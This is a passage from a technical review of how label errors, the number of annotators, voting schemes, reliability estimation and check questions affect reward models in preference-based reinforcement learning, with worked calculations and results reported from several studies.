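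The first column isn't free of errors, because the original human labels contain some. If the original error rate is e₀ and a further fraction e of the labels is flipped, the signal is (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2e) times its full strength. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore reduces the signal to 60% of what it was before, whatever the original error rate.

#### A worse reward, the same score

The Preference Transformer's scores on individual datasets show damage that the averages hide. The number in brackets is the correlation between the learned reward and the task reward over all recorded steps. A value of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

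| Dataset | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 74.5 (0.04) | 86.3 (0.08) | 49.8 (0.03) | 58.7 (−0.04) |
| hopper-medium-expert | 89.6 (−0.09) | 78.5 (−0.01) | 68.1 (0.08) | 53.1 (0.04) |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 74.4 (0.34) | 74.6 (0.27) | 71.7 (0.19) | 61.5 (0.04) |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.7 (0.50) | 109.9 (0.33) | 109.4 (0.11) | 93.7 (−0.14) |
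| kitchen-partial | 59.5 (0.22) | 59.3 (0.07) | 58.6 (−0.10) | 50.9 (−0.15) |
| kitchen-mixed | 53.3 (0.01) | 53.4 (−0.26) | 44.7 (−0.26) | 49.5 (−0.24) |

When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for walker2d-medium-expert, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11, but the agent's score didn't change. In other experiments, this dataset had already given nearly the same score with every source of reward. The flips damaged the reward model, but the recordings were good enough to produce a strong agent anyway. On the partial kitchen dataset, the correlation turned negative while the score fell by less than a point.

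The correlation is an imperfect measure because human annotators may reasonably judge by something other than the task reward. On the Hopper datasets, it is close to zero even without added flips. But the annotators' criteria can't explain why the correlation falls as the flip rate rises, because their original judgments are the same in every column.

The rule of thumb also suggests that much of the agent's performance comes from the recordings. At 40% flips, 500 labels are worth about 20 clean ones and 100 labels about four, but the Preference Transformer keeps 80% of its average score, so either a handful of good labels is enough for these tasks or they barely require a good reward.

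#### Which labels flip matters too

Some scores rise as the error rate increases. On hopper-medium-expert, DPPO scored 108.1 without added flips, 100.3 with 10%, 28.9 with 20% and 55.1 with 40%. There is no obvious reason why doubling the number of flips would help. The spread between runs is large, at 29 points for the 20% result, so chance in training may explain part of the reversal. The rest may depend on which labels were flipped, since with a few hundred labels or fewer, random draws can differ in how many of the most informative comparisons they include. Repeating the training on several independent draws would show how much the selection affects the score.

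With more labels, the result should depend less on chance. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 scripted labels in their experiments with flips, and their method's performance declined more smoothly. Without flips, its return averaged 847 over four Quadruped tasks and 763 over four Walker tasks. For the runs with flips, they give only curves. On Quadruped, performance fell gradually up to a flip rate of 20%, where the method still outperformed all the competing ones. On Walker, performance stayed largely stable until a clear drop at 20%. The formula predicts the drop near 50% in their other Quadruped test.

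By the rule of thumb, 2,000 labels with 20% flipped are worth about 720 clean ones. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues cut the number of clean labels on Quadruped from 2,000 to 200, and performance fell by only about 10%. With the equivalent of 720 clean labels, it should fall by less than that, which is consistent with a gradual decline. This is only a rough check, because the two experiments drew their clips differently.

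### Errors that cluster

In all these flip experiments, an obvious pair is as likely to get a wrong label as a difficult one. People are more likely to be wrong when two clips are hard to tell apart, and they may all be misled by the same feature of a clip. The same overall error rate can therefore have quite different effects, depending on which labels are wrong. In the following example, annotators comparing clips of a walking robot were asked to prefer the faster one, and 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

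| Where the 100 errors fall | What the labels teach the reward model |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all pairs | The right order everywhere, with the strength of about 640 clean labels |
| On half of the 200 closest pairs, at random | Nothing about the close pairs, but the right order for the other 800 |
| On all 100 pairs in which the faster robot leans forward | That leaning forward is bad |

#### Errors on close pairs

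The errors in the second row do less harm than those in the first. They leave 800 effective labels instead of 640, and the lost comparisons are the ones where a mistake matters least. More generally, if errors are independent, the rule of thumb gives the fewest effective labels for a given average error rate when every label is equally likely to be wrong. Experiments that flip all labels with equal probability may therefore exaggerate the harm from errors people make because clips are hard to tell apart.

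Results from Atari support this. In Enduro, the score rises continuously with the car's speed, so nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues failed to separate many of these pairs, but it learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well. In Qbert, human labels didn't capture whether the character had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but the reward learned from them still matched the game score well over longer stretches of play.

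Random choice in B-Pref also concentrates its errors on close pairs, and it often led to poor agents. This seems to contradict the Atari results, but without the error rate for random choice, we can't tell whether the agents did poorly because of which pairs were mislabeled or how many.

Active selection may increase this kind of error because it tends to pick close pairs. When Lee and colleagues chose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty on Quadruped, the script marked more of them as ties than it did with other selection methods. The agents still earned more reward, but the script's labels were never wrong. A person who had to choose a winner would probably make more mistakes on these pairs than on random ones, so an error rate measured on random pairs would underestimate the error rate on actively selected pairs.

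#### Errors that people share

In the third row of the example, the overall error rate is still 10%, but it is 100% among pairs where the faster robot leans forward. The reward model learns the wrong rule for these pairs, so the agent may walk upright and slowly. Collecting more labels makes the model more confident in the mistake. The rule of thumb fails here because it measures only the strength of the signal, on the assumption that its direction is correct.

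The Breakout and Pong annotators had a similar effect when they favoured hitting the ball. Whether their labels count as errors depends on what they were asked to judge, but the reward model cannot distinguish a shared error from a shared preference.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines several ways the chance of a wrong label can depend on features of the clips, and tests several existing algorithms with these errors on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Existing methods for removing noise had difficulty detecting the errors. The paper also finds similar patterns in labels from vision-language models (AI systems that judge images and text), so replacing human annotators with such a model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem.

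Methods that look for labels with a high loss can detect random flips, because a random flip usually contradicts what the reward model has learned from similar pairs. If all the labels for similar pairs contain the same error, the model learns to predict it, and the wrong labels have a low loss. A correct label among them would then have a high loss, so these methods would flag it as the error.

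## How does the number of annotators change the result?

The number of annotators can mean how many people share the work or how many label each pair. With about 2,000 labels to collect, 100 people can label 20 different pairs each, or three people can all label the same 667 pairs. Sharing the work among more people brings more criteria into the labels, while having several people label each pair lets a majority outvote individual mistakes.

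Yuan and colleagues say the number of annotators is one reason agents' performance varies, but they don't vary that number in any of their main experiments. A team of about 100 workers labelled all 30 datasets, so fewer people may have labelled any single dataset. The available evidence comes from calculations, simulated annotators and a few small experiments with real people.

### More people sharing the work

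Suppose annotators watching a walking robot differ in how much speed they would give up for steadiness, and this trade-off has a crowd average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If M people label equal shares of the pairs, the trade-off in the combined labels typically differs from the crowd average by 0.3/√M. That difference is 0.30 for one annotator, 0.13 for five, 0.06 for 29 and 0.03 for 100, so most of the benefit comes from the first few people. Adding people doesn't reduce the random error from having only 2,000 labels.

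Averaging labels from many annotators may not give the researcher the result they want. If 60 of 100 annotators always prefer the faster robot and 40 always prefer the steadier one, the combined labels favour the faster robot 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.4. People who can barely tell the clips apart could produce the same labels. A single annotator would give a much clearer signal, but might be one of the 40 who prefer the steadier robot.

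### Crowds and single annotators on a navigation task

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) trained agents on labels from two crowds and two individuals. The simulated agent had to travel between the two farthest of four rooms connected by narrow doors. Annotators chose which of two positions was closer to the goal.

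| Annotators | People | Labels | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert crowd | 66 | 445 | 7 |
| Expert crowd | 29 | 752 | 26 |
| One non-expert | 1 | 327 | 327 |
| One expert | 1 | 341 | 341 |

The non-expert crowd came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the expert crowd, mostly computer scientists and roboticists, came from a university mailing list. Balsells and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that non-expert labels don't make the agent worse. The groups also differed in expertise and in how many labels they gave, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of annotators.

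The training method, GEAR, is also unusually tolerant of wrong labels. It uses labels only to choose, partly at random, intermediate positions for the agent to aim for. The policy then learns to reach the positions the agent visited. A wrong label can lead the agent to explore in a poor direction, but it doesn't change what counts as reaching the goal. Annotators are also asked about distance, which leaves little room for personal taste, although one might judge it in a straight line and another along the route through the doors.

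The team also used crowds to train two real robots, each starting from about ten human demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room using 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl using 200 labels from 22 people in an hour. Annotators answered 12 questions in about two minutes, so the 453 labels took only about 75 minutes of work. One person could have done that much labelling but would have had to stay available for eight hours, so a crowd solves a scheduling problem even if it doesn't improve the labels.

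### Five people judging what looks human

Personal taste matters more in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Five people watched pairs of videos of simulated robot hands and chose the more human-like movement, or answered "not sure". They gave 1,000 answers in each of four rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained a reward model and used it with the task reward to tune the policies.

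The same five people then compared the tuned policies with the original ones in 500 trials per comparison. The last column excludes "not sure" answers.

| Comparison | Tuned policy preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Tuned policy's share of clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1, training tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| After round 4, training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% |
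| After round 4, new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% |

The small advantage after one round could be due to chance, but the advantage after four rounds is too large for that. However, the tuned policies did worse on the training tasks, with an average success rate of 47%, compared with 55% for the original policies.

Five annotators were therefore enough to teach the agents a style that the same five people recognised. The experiment doesn't show that other people would recognise it, so it doesn't establish the "universal" prior of the paper's title. These percentages also pool everyone's answers, so one or two people with strong opinions could account for much of the gain. A better test would train the reward model on four people's labels and have the fifth person judge the result, then repeat this with each person as the judge.

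### Several votes on the same pair

When several people label the same pair, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. If each annotator is right with probability a and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$a_3 = a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

If annotators are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the 42% chance that all three are right and the 42% chance that exactly two are. With five annotators, the majority is right 90% of the time.

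These votes cost three or five times as much per pair. With a fixed budget of 2,000 labels, the researcher must choose between more pairs and more accurate labels. The two options can be compared using the rule for counting effective labels, n(1 − 2e)². The last column repeats the calculation for pairs where a person who made no slips would choose the same clip 90% of the time.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Accuracy after voting | Equivalent clean labels, preference near 0.5 | The same, preference of 0.9 |
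|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 75% | 500 | 214 |
| 3 | 667 | 84% | 315 | 163 |
| 5 | 400 | 90% | 252 | 152 |

In both columns, labelling 2,000 pairs once is the best use of the budget. Under the simple rule, this holds however unreliable the annotators are. Write s for 1 − 2e, the strength of the signal in a single label. A vote of three raises it to

$$s_3 = \frac{3s - s^3}{2}$$

which is never more than 1.5 times s. The effective number of labels per pair depends on the square of the signal, so it rises by a factor of at most 2.25, while the cost rises by a factor of three.

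Part of the loss comes from discarding the minority vote. If the reward model trains on all three answers, the 667 pairs are worth about 333 clean labels, still well below 500. The advantage of single labels nearly disappears only when the preference is almost certain. At a preference of 0.99, the three rows would be worth 26, 23 and 25 clean labels.

This calculation is a prediction, because neither Balsells and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues trained agents on both kinds of label set. In a direct test, the same crowd would label 2,000 different pairs once each in one condition and 667 pairs three times each in the other. Researchers would then train several agents on each set of labels and repeat the test with other crowds.

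### When repeated labels are worth the cost

Labelling each pair more than once makes sense when pairs are scarcer than annotators' time. This rarely happens with offline datasets, but a real robot may produce only a few useful clips a day. If only 100 pairs exist, extra labels can't go to new pairs. One label per pair is then worth 25 clean labels in total, three per pair are worth 47, and five per pair are worth 63.

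A small number of repeated labels can also show how reliable the annotators are. If two people are each right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, because both are right on 56.25% and both are wrong on 6.25%. Working backwards, an agreement rate of A implies an accuracy of

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labels and uses 1,600 to label one pair each and 400 to label 200 other pairs twice. The agreement rate on those 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which puts the estimated accuracy between roughly 71% and 78%. The whole set is worth about 480 clean labels, only 4% fewer than if every label had gone to a separate pair. The estimate assumes independent mistakes, equally reliable annotators and no ties.

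In a test set, accurate labels matter more than the number of pairs. A reward model that picks the right clip 85% of the time would match only 68% of single labels from annotators with 75% accuracy, but 78% of majority labels from five such annotators. A test set could also include only the pairs on which three annotators all agree. Their shared answer would be right 96% of the time, but they would agree on only 44% of the pairs. In practice, the remaining pairs would mostly be easy, so the test would show little about how the reward model handles close comparisons.

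### Mistakes that survive the vote

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly treats annotators as equally reliable and statistically independent. If annotators all misjudge some clips in the same way, the calculations above are too optimistic.

For example, annotators might be right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary pairs but only 15% of the time on 20 pairs with a misleading camera angle. Their average accuracy would still be 75%.

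| Votes per pair | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 3% | 80% |

More votes can never raise overall accuracy above 80%. They also make the labels on misleading pairs worse, because the few annotators who judge correctly despite the camera angle are outvoted. With one label per pair, the reward model would occasionally receive their correct answers. Recruiting different people doesn't help if they see the same clips from the same angle, but a second camera angle or a clearer instruction might.

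### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careful annotator the same influence as a careless one. Weighted voting corrects this if the researcher knows how reliable each person is. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carl are each right 70% of the time. Ana prefers clip 1 and the other two prefer clip 2. The odds in favour of clip 1 are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 3.5$$

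so Ana is right with a probability of 78%, although she lost the vote.

Researchers normally don't know these accuracies. In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them without knowing the correct answers, and much later work on crowdsourcing builds on their model. In its general form, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely they are to give each answer for each correct answer. The table can therefore describe someone who overuses ties or favours the clip on the left. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each annotator a single accuracy.

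Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all label the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| Pattern of answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 21 |
| Carl disagrees with the other two | 21 |

The estimation method, called expectation-maximization, alternates between guessing the correct answers and guessing the accuracies. Applied to the one-coin model, with both clips equally likely to be better, it works like this:

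1. Start with the majority answers. Ana agrees with the majority on 89 pairs, and Ben and Carl on 79 each, so their first estimated accuracies are 89%, 79% and 79%.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. When Ana disagrees with the other two, she is right with a probability of 36%.
3. Recalculate each person's accuracy, counting an answer with a 36% probability of being correct as 0.36 of a correct answer. The new estimates are 88%, 75% and 75%.
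4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the third round, the probability that Ana is right when she disagrees with the others passes 50%. The estimates settle at 95%, 70% and 70%, so the method uses Ana's label on the 11 pairs where the other two disagree with her.

Agreement rates explain why this is possible. Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 58 pairs, but each agrees with Ana on 68. If two annotators make mistakes independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their signal strengths. For Ben and Carl this product is 0.16, which gives each a signal strength of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%. For Ana and Ben it is 0.36, so Ana's signal strength is 0.9 and her accuracy is 95%.

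The same calculation can give misleading accuracy estimates when annotators share mistakes. Suppose the same camera angle misleads both Ben and Carl, and they agree on 90 pairs, while each still agrees with Ana on 68. The model would then estimate Ben's and Carl's accuracy at about 95% and Ana's at 70%. It can't distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement caused by a shared mistake.

Estimating each person's reliability also becomes harder as the work is spread over more people. If 100 people share 2,000 labels equally, each gives only 20. Even if the researcher knew all the correct answers, the estimated accuracy of someone who is right 75% of the time would have a standard error of about ten points. A confusion matrix for three possible answers has six independent probabilities to estimate from the same 20 labels. If each pair also has only one label, no two people have labeled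 the same pair, so the Dawid-Skene model has no agreement from which to estimate reliability.

Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that expectation-maximization can settle on a poor solution if it starts from bad initial estimates, and that the basic model assumes each annotator is equally accurate on every item. Extensions such as GLAD give each item a difficulty, which allows for extra mistakes on close pairs but adds more quantities to estimate.

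### Reliability estimates inside reinforcement learning

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern's Crowd-PrefRL brought reliability estimates to preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the method estimates each user's reliability and combines several users' judgments of each pair while the agent trains online. It can also identify minority viewpoints, which a plain majority vote would erase.

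In the setting that Chhan and colleagues tested, every user labelled every pair. This provides the overlap needed to compare users, but with ten users, a budget of 2,000 labels covers only 200 pairs. Even if the answers are combined perfectly, those pairs are equivalent to at most 200 clean labels. Labelling 2,000 pairs once each, with annotators who are 75% accurate, is equivalent to 500.

#### Four simulated trainers giving advice

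Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reliability from a different kind of feedback. Their agent receives the task reward throughout training, and trainers also tell it whether individual actions were right or wrong. The method extends an earlier algorithm for a single trainer, called Advise. If trainer l is right with probability C_l, and Δ_l is that trainer's number of "right" answers minus "wrong" answers for an action, the feedback multiplies the odds that the action is best by

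$$\prod_l \left(\frac{C_l}{1 - C_l}\right)^{\Delta_l}$$

The experiments used four simulated trainers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the most accurate trainer approves of an action and the other three reject it. The odds that the action is good rise by a factor of 9 × 0.25 × 0.67 × 2.33, or 3.5. The last factor is greater than 1 because the least accurate trainer is right only 30% of the time, so a rejection from this trainer is evidence that the action was good.

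The algorithm isn't given these accuracies, so it alternates between estimating which actions are best and estimating how reliable each trainer is. Dawid and Skene's method works in much the same way, but this algorithm also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Erskine and colleagues tested the accuracy estimation in a small version of Pac-Man. An agent with its accuracy setting fixed at 0.8 did poorly when the true value was different, while an agent that estimated the accuracy did well at every value from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent given the correct accuracy from the start did best.

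They then used the four trainers to teach an agent to control blood sugar in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The scores are the percentage of time during training that blood sugar stayed in the target range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 ± 1.4 | 49.5 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 ± 3.6 | 69.6 ± 1.9 | 75.6 ± 0.9 |
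| Adult | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 80.4 ± 3.7 | 88.6 ± 1.7 |

In Pac-Man, the area under the learning curve was 547 without feedback, 632 with feedback on random actions and 661 with feedback on uncertain ones. The gain in a taxi game was small, from 201 without feedback to 209 with feedback on random actions and 210 with feedback on uncertain ones.

Feedback from a mixed group clearly helped, but these experiments don't show that four trainers are better than one, because every agent that received feedback had the same four trainers. The rule for effective labels suggests that the best trainer alone might have been enough. Four labels from the trainer with 90% accuracy are worth about 2.6 clean labels, while one label from each of the four trainers is worth 1.2. Adding people helps only if it adds labels or new criteria, and less accurate trainers reduce the value of the average label.

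#### Trust weights that can turn negative

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the cost of repeated labels by letting the reward model connect annotators who have never seen the same pair. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives annotator k a trust weight α_k in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha_k (R_1 - R_0)\right)$$

Training updates the reward model and the trust weights at the same time. If an annotator's labels usually match the reward model's current ranking, that annotator's weight rises. If the labels are unrelated to the ranking, the weight moves toward zero and the labels lose influence. If they usually contradict the ranking, the weight becomes negative and a label for clip 1 counts as evidence for clip 2, so an annotator who had confused the two buttons would still contribute useful information.

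This flexibility creates an ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the labels fit equally well whether the method has found the right reward or its exact opposite. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in everyone. The majority then determines the direction in which the reward first moves. They tested this starting point on artificial data with four simulated annotators and 200 runs per mixture:

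| Simulated annotators | Right direction, starting from zero | Right direction, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The balance between reliable and reversed annotators matters more than the total number of annotators. With ten annotators, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. When the two groups were equal in size, its success rate was close to chance.

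In one experiment, agents trained online with three reliable simulated annotators and one who gave reversed labels. Each annotator labelled different pairs, and the results were averaged over ten runs. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the task reward. RIME, which handles suspect labels one at a time without tracking who gave them, reached about half that success rate, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. In a task where a robot runs, TriTrust-PBRL achieved a return of about 800, while the best alternative reached at most 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random, because random labels contain no information about preferences to recover.

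In a test on a two-legged walker, a group of two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed one produced a return of 533 after 500 labels. When a third random annotator replaced the reversed one, the return was 263. Across four such comparisons, the group with the reversed annotator did better in three and had an average advantage of 98 points. The advantage had largely disappeared by 3,000 labels. Each condition had only five runs, but the direction of the difference agrees with the effective-label rule, under which labels from an annotator who is always wrong are as useful as labels from one who is always right.

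On the same walker, Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version of the Dawid-Skene model that estimates how often each annotator reverses the correct label. Its return levelled off at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950. The simulation may have given TriTrust-PBRL an advantage, because the annotators differed only in the kind of trust value it estimates. Real people differ in more ways, and their reliability can vary with the kind of clip.

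The method could also mishandle labels from people who judge by a different criterion. Suppose three annotators prefer faster robots and a fourth prefers steadier ones. If the faster robot is usually less steady, the fourth annotator's labels will mostly contradict the reward model, and their trust weight may turn negative. A negative weight reverses the labels, so they would train the agent to be less steady, whereas discarding them would only ignore this person's preference. Hosseini and colleagues tested only simulated annotators, so their results don't show how often this would happen in a real crowd.

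## How well do checks during label collection work?

Check questions are a simpler way to measure reliability than comparing annotators with each other. An expert labels some pairs in advance, and each annotator's answers to those pairs give a direct estimate of that person's accuracy. A check used to reject labels during collection is an ex-ante filter. Such filters separate careful annotators from careless ones, and one study's pipeline for control tasks reached 98% agreement with experts. But the study didn't train an agent on unfiltered labels, so it didn't measure the filter's effect on performance.

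### The Uni-RLHF pipeline

Yuan and colleagues collected their crowdsourced labels in five steps:

1. Each annotator received a task description and rules for judging the clips.
2. The researchers labelled five examples themselves and explained each choice in detail.
3. They included a small set of pairs with expert labels, which served as check questions.
4. They discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.
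5. They looked through the incoming labels for common problems and revised the task description.

The fourth step must apply to batches of labels, since a single label is either right or wrong. Presumably the researchers discarded a whole batch, or everything from one annotator, when too many check answers were wrong. They don't report the threshold, the number of check questions, the share of labels they rejected or how much they paid. They also don't say whether the check questions were hidden, so annotators may have been able to recognise them. The timing is unclear too, because one passage describes filtering during collection and another describes two rounds afterwards.

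Anyone who wants to copy the pipeline needs these details, because a filter that rejects half of the labels doubles the price of each label kept. Rejection rates can be that high, as the screening in the question-wording experiment showed.

### The accuracy test

To test the pipeline, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 segments from the left-turn driving task. Five "crowdsourcing instances", probably individual workers, then each annotated 100 trajectories in three settings. In the first, they saw only the task description. The second added the five worked examples, and the third added the filter. The researchers report that each addition significantly improved accuracy, with the third setting reaching 98% agreement with the experts. They give the accuracies for the first two settings only in a chart.

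Each setting appears to have used a different set of 100 segments, since the total was 300. If so, an easier third set could explain part of the gain. If the same people worked through the settings in order, practice could also explain part of it. The pipeline also combined the filter with revisions to the task description, and the test may not separate their effects.

With only five annotators, one person can greatly change the average accuracy. Suppose four of them are right 98% of the time and the fifth is right 60% of the time. Their average is about 90%, and removing the fifth raises it to 98% without any improvement in the others' work.

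#### What 98% agreement means

The filter kept labels partly because they agreed with the experts, and the test then scored them on that same agreement. If the check questions also counted towards the score, they inflated it, but probably only slightly. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone guesses at random and the filter keeps those who get at least eight of ten check questions right. These people average 82% on the check questions and still only 50% on everything else. If the ten check questions are among the 100 scored pairs, they average 53% overall, only three points more than they would without the overlap.

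A filter can also only choose among existing labels, so what remains can't be more accurate than the best annotator's work. Reaching 98% means that some ordinary workers almost always agreed with the experts once they had seen the examples.

The 98% is less surprising given the task, because the left-turn rules come in strict order and leave little room for opinion. For the walking robot, annotators must decide whether a gait is abnormal, and a careful worker could easily disagree with an expert about a slight limp. Yuan and colleagues report this test for no other task, so the 98% doesn't show how accurate their 30 datasets are overall.

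Selecting people who agree with experts also doesn't guarantee accurate labels. If the experts misjudge a kind of clip, the filter rejects the people who judge it correctly. Yuan and colleagues describe the process as aligning the crowd's intent with the experts'. This suits a researcher who wants expert-like labels at lower cost, but not one who wants to know what people in general prefer.

### Ten questions and a pass mark of eight

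How well a filter works depends mostly on the number of check questions and the pass mark. If an annotator is right with probability a on each of ten questions, the probability of getting at least eight right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{10-k}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. In an even mix of the two types, 85% of those who pass are the more accurate type, so average accuracy rises from 75% to about 85%. The table shows the results that other tests would give with the same mix.

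| Questions | Pass mark | Good annotators rejected | Poor annotators accepted | Average accuracy of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% | 82% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 5% | 88% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% | 88% |
| 50 | 40 | 1% | 0.2% | 90% |

Halving the test to five questions doubles the share of poor annotators who pass. Raising the pass mark to nine keeps most of them out but rejects a quarter of the good ones. A test of 20 questions keeps out about as many poor annotators and rejects far fewer good ones. Further screening would add little, because the average can't exceed 90% in this crowd.

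The expert labels can be wrong too. If the answer key has the wrong clip for one question in ten, an annotator with 90% accuracy matches it only 82% of the time, and their chance of passing the ten-question test falls from 93% to 74%.

### What the filter costs

The ten-question test rejects 45% of this crowd, but the rejected labels contain some information. By the effective-label rule, 2,000 unfiltered labels with 75% accuracy are worth 500 clean ones. After filtering, about 1,100 labels remain with 85% accuracy, and these are worth about 550 clean ones. Filtering therefore increases the number of effective labels by only about 10%, before counting the cost of the check questions.

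The rule favours filtering least when preferences are weak. For pairs on which an error-free annotator would choose the same clip 90% of the time, the corresponding figures are 214 and 292, a gain of more than a third.

The cost of the checks depends on how many labels each person supplies and when the test happens. The next table shows how many clean labels a budget of 2,000 paid answers, including answers to check questions, is worth when preferences are weak.

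| Procedure | 20 labels per person | 200 labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 500 | 500 |
| Ten check questions mixed in, failed annotators' labels discarded | 367 | 525 |
| Ten-question test first, only those who pass continue | 525 | 920 |

Mixing ten check questions into 20 ordinary ones spends a third of the budget on questions with known answers, and the filter does more harm than good. The filter needs about 100 labels per person to break even. Testing people first is much cheaper because the researcher pays those who fail for only ten answers.

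Someone can pass an entrance test and then stop paying attention, which hidden questions detect. A researcher could combine the two by giving a short test at the start and spreading a few hidden questions through the work. The researcher would then not need to base any decision on the hidden questions alone, and could also use their results to weight each person's labels.

### Which pairs make good check questions

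The pass-mark calculation uses one number for accuracy, but people do better on obvious pairs than on close ones. Researchers choose obvious pairs as check questions because the right answer has to be beyond dispute. These questions expose some kinds of carelessness but not others.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two kinds of inattention. An annotator may pay full attention to some pairs and guess on the rest, or may look at every pair superficially. They model superficial attention by shrinking the difference in reward within the Bradley-Terry formula. In the following example, one annotator guesses on half of the pairs and another perceives every difference in reward at half its size.

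| Annotator | Accuracy on obvious pairs (difference of 6) | Accuracy on close pairs (difference of 1) | Chance of getting at least 8 of 10 obvious pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive | 99.8% | 73% | almost 100% |
| Guesses on half of the pairs | 75% | 62% | 52% |
| Looks superficially at all pairs | 95% | 62% | 99% |

The two careless annotators are equally bad on close pairs, but the test catches the guesser about half the time and almost never catches the superficial annotator. A high pass rate on obvious clips is therefore weak evidence that annotators judge close pairs well, and the pairs that active selection sends them are often close.

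#### Ordinary-looking questions or instructions

Surveys often use another kind of check, a question that tells participants which answer to select. Liu and colleagues compared these instructed questions with what they call golden questions, which look like the ordinary questions but have a clear answer. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a marketplace for paid study participants, to label pairs of language-model replies.

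Liu and colleagues chose the golden questions with a reward model. For each pair of replies, the model predicts the probability that people prefer the first, and the pairs with predictions farthest from one half become candidates. In the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of six existing preference datasets. They suggest that experts could then remove any unsuitable questions.

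Annotators were split into those who answered every check question correctly and those who made at least one mistake, and the two groups were compared on their accuracy on the remaining pairs. The gap was larger with golden questions than with instructed ones. Instructed questions test only whether annotators are reading, while golden questions also test the kind of judgment the job requires.

This supports using real pairs as check questions for video clips as well. Liu and colleagues also take the result as a sign that golden questions influence behaviour more strongly, but a difference between people who passed and people who failed can't establish that, because it concerns who gets selected. Choosing questions by a model's certainty is also risky, because the filter will favour annotators who share the model's biases. In control tasks, a researcher who picked check questions by the largest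 gaps in task reward might reject people who mark down a fast robot that is about to fall.

### When annotators adjust to the test

Annotators may respond to a check by doing just enough to pass it. If the test is long, they know how careless they can be and still pass. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 80. Someone who could get 95% right with full effort can let their accuracy fall to 88% and still pass about 99% of the time.

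Liu and colleagues analyse this as a contract in which the company pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing, and the annotator weighs the bonus against the effort. If annotators didn't adapt, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of check questions, n. When they do adapt, and the company sets the contract to keep their effort at the level it wants, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to

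$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

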